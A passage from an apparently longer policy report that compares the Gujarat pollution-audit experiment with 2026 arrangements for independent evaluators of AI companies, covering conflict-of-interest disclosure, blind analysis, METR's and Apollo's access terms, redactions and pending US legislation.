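2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
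3. Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The next table covers all the pollutants near the end of the second year. The figures come from the researchers' regressions, so they are approximate.

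| Share of readings | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, engineers | New rules, auditors | New rules, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Just below the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points under the old rules and by about 5 points under the new ones. Under the new rules, they still falsely reported some readings as just below the limit.

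Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. They had the same training and equipment in both places, so greater skill can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that pay and role can matter more than skill, at least when experts are knowingly misreporting.

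Factories responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because they released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules raise this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of factories' readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

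### Why the parts of the reform need each other

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because auditors' readings at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year might have caused the rise.

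Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when engineers re-measure some of the readings. A higher fee doesn't help much if auditors can take it and invent the numbers. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

If the engineers re-measure a fifth of the readings, picking each one independently, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one of ten readings that an auditor invented. A single mismatch proves little, since pollution varies from day to day. But these honest differences should average out over many readings, so an auditor whose numbers are still lower on average would seem to be underreporting.

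The Gujarat experiment is mainly evidence about dishonesty, because auditors who report measurements they never took do so knowingly. Sincere bias may respond differently to the same safeguards. In the E-Settle experiment, agents who earned a bonus for accuracy still gave private estimates that favoured their clients. Re-measurement reveals a bias whether or not the expert is aware of it. Random assignment should also reduce sincere bias if auditors come to think of the regulator, not the factory, as their client, though the Gujarat experiment did not test this.

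Gujarat later adopted part of the reform. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. 3ie dates the regulator's approval to 2012 and the revised scheme to January 2015. Both organisations have a reason to advertise the study's influence, because 3ie helped to fund the experiment and Duflo co-founded J-PAL, a research network. Neither announcement is evidence that the permanent scheme works as well as the experiment did.

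### Telling readers about a conflict of interest

The regulator, the factories and the auditors had all known that the old audits were unreliable. But the regulator did not know which reports were false, so its staff barely reviewed them. Disclosing a conflict of interest, a cheap and common safeguard, has the same weakness because readers learn that a report may be biased but not by how much.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high exaggerated the value, and they exaggerated more when the person they were advising knew about their incentive. The people who knew allowed for some exaggeration, but not enough, and their estimates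 were worse than those of people who didn't know.

For example, suppose an adviser would normally add $4 to the true value, and an unsuspecting listener believes it, for an error of $4. If the adviser adds $8 after disclosure and the listener subtracts $3, the error rises to $5. The adviser may add more to cancel the discount he expects, or because he feels that a listener who has been warned can't complain.

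Later experiments found disclosure more helpful in some situations. When advisers could turn down a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to do so (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). Disclosure rules could therefore help where evaluators can choose whether to own shares in a developer, but an employee can't so easily avoid having a stake in her employer's success.

Readers may also distrust sponsored research too broadly. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials and found that the doctors trusted a trial less when it had industry funding, even if its methods were rigorous. Some distrust is reasonable, since sponsored drug trials report better results than others, but distrusting all the published trials equally doesn't correct for the unpublished ones.

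Disclosing an influence on a report is more useful when readers would struggle to guess it. For example, METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A statement that a developer has an interest in its own system card would add little, because readers already know that the developer wrote it.

### Blind analysis and adversarial collaboration

In a blind analysis, researchers make their analytic choices before they can see the result. Physicists sometimes add a secret number to their data and subtract it only after they have settled on an analysis. Preregistering drug trials has a similar purpose, but blinding also lets researchers adapt to problems they find in the real data.

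Blinding would prevent the selective checking that can bias a skilled tester's results. A tester who doesn't know which scores are disappointing can't look for faults only in those. For instance, an AI developer could have graders score answers from several companies' models without telling them which model wrote each answer.

The best evidence for blinding concerns people who judge outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected clinical trials in which some assessors knew each patient's treatment and others didn't, and found that the assessors who knew reported larger benefits on average. These outcomes were subjective, so blinding would probably matter less for a test that software can score. Blinding also can't stop a company from leaving out a result after unblinding.

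In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design or analyse a study together. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) tried this after Kahneman found that happiness stops rising with income above a certain level and Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Together, they found that happiness levelled off only for the least happy people. This collaboration succeeded, but it is one case, and opponents who agree to work together may be unusually willing to change their minds.

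In the dispute over immigration research, Borjas, Breznau and their critics could have agreed on how to treat the four contested teams before anyone saw how the choice changed the result. Similarly, a developer and an outside critic could agree, before testing a model, on which score would put it above a safety threshold.

### Pledges to let outsiders in

AI companies have recently chosen a different safeguard, the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model shortly before release, which is too late to catch incidents that arise earlier in development, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models, and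 nobody can learn this by testing the model alone.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

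Evaluators answered on 18 September with a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), they asked for the same access as a company's own assessors, contact with its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also asked each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter. The evaluators stand to gain influence and better research material from wider access, but the conditions would also make it harder for a company to hide a result.

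On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their pledges. One said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

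Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

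These replies partly confirm the story, since Anthropic acknowledged that it kept the right to approve some reports. But the sources were anonymous, and a party that asks for control in a negotiation may not get it.

### How much the evaluators could publish

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

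Other evaluators get less access and freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom. Testing a new partner before trusting it with secrets is sensible, but the prospect of more access and freedom gives an evaluator a reason to please the company, much as auditors in Gujarat gained from a reputation for leniency.

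In its first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

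Redactions like these need not bias METR's conclusion, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the report. But they do stop readers from checking the conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR to have chosen well among them.

Outsiders could learn something from how many redactions hide alarming evidence and how many hide reassuring evidence. A large imbalance might suggest that a company is not only protecting secrets, but an honest company's redactions could also be lopsided. It has more reason to redact a technique that greatly speeds up research, which is both alarming and valuable to a rival, than one that fails.

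An evaluator may also soften its own report. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Reuters reports that OpenAI redacted nonpublic information and that the evaluators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

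METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting. An evaluator can therefore have a conflict of interest without being paid. Without the draft, readers can't tell whether the new emphasis was fairer to OpenAI or just more favorable.

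OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it doesn't have an employee's general access.

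Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A tighter rule lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to reveal that managers ignored a warning.

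### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

AI developers choose their own evaluators, which creates a conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reduces this conflict by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

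Some of the arrangements are less independent. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the URL of an earlier TNW story, linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic is paying the firm and has itself said that evaluation should not work this way. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

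Even unpaid evaluators depend on companies to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some evidence suggests that METR can resist this pressure. It published its critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later. Granting that access after criticism also counts in Anthropic's favour, although the review had accepted the company's conclusion about the risk.

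### What the law requires

American law does little to make these evaluators independent. Leading AI companies promised independent evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. But the one-page accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), would go further. This report's only detailed source on the bill's rules for assessors is an opinion newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. According to the newsletter, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development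 spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their plans are good enough.

The Department of Commerce would license these organisations, and the bill has provisions on their conflicts of interest. Congress's auditors would examine each year whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent. According to the newsletter, a shortage of assessors could delay small companies' products. A shortage could also weaken the audits, because a regulator would hesitate to withdraw a firm's licence if only three firms were qualified.

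OpenAI supports a bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside audits alone are not enough, and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

The bill was still unfinished at the start of December. One of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November (Akul Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, his co-author Lori Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce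 them.

California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most advanced models. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced them with federal rules, while Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict. California's law, passed in 2025, requires developers to describe the part that outside evaluators played, but not to hire an independent auditor.

California law also protects employees who assess or manage severe risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover conversations with outside evaluators, so it may offer little help to employees like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, two of whom said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside organisations.

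A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

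### How the AI arrangements compare with Gujarat's

The arrangement between METR and Anthropic is one of the most independent so far, but it includes only some of the Gujarat reforms.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | METR takes no payment |
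| Who re-checks the work? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | Nobody routinely |
| Who controls the report? | The auditor, who wants more work from the factory | The auditor, whom the factory can't replace | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions |

METR avoids the problem of payment by working for free, but a whole industry can't rely on evaluators doing that. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that gives evaluators a fixed fee. Selecting evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills and they specialise in different risks. Evaluators could still be drawn at random from the organisations qualified for each kind of test.

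The largest gap in these safeguards is re-checking. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random fifth of METR's tests, which would reveal mistakes as well as bias. This would work well for a hacking test with a clear score, but less well for a question such as how much AI has sped up a company's research, where two honest evaluators could disagree and nobody knows the right answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy on such questions would be unfair.

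Developers have good reasons to resist some of this. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could pass the method to a rival, even unintentionally, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Technology companies normally forbid the firms they work with to share such information. Some details could also help criminals or speed up the race that worries the evaluators. The companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work, but this could stop employees from speaking frankly. They have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

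Gujarat had less of this problem because its auditors reported to a regulator instead of publishing everything. AI evaluators could likewise give a full report to a government agency and a redacted one to the public, just as the STREAM standard lets an independent body vouch for details too dangerous to publish. The agency could judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result. It would need staff who could understand the evidence, and developers would have to trust it with information worth billions of dollars to their competitors.
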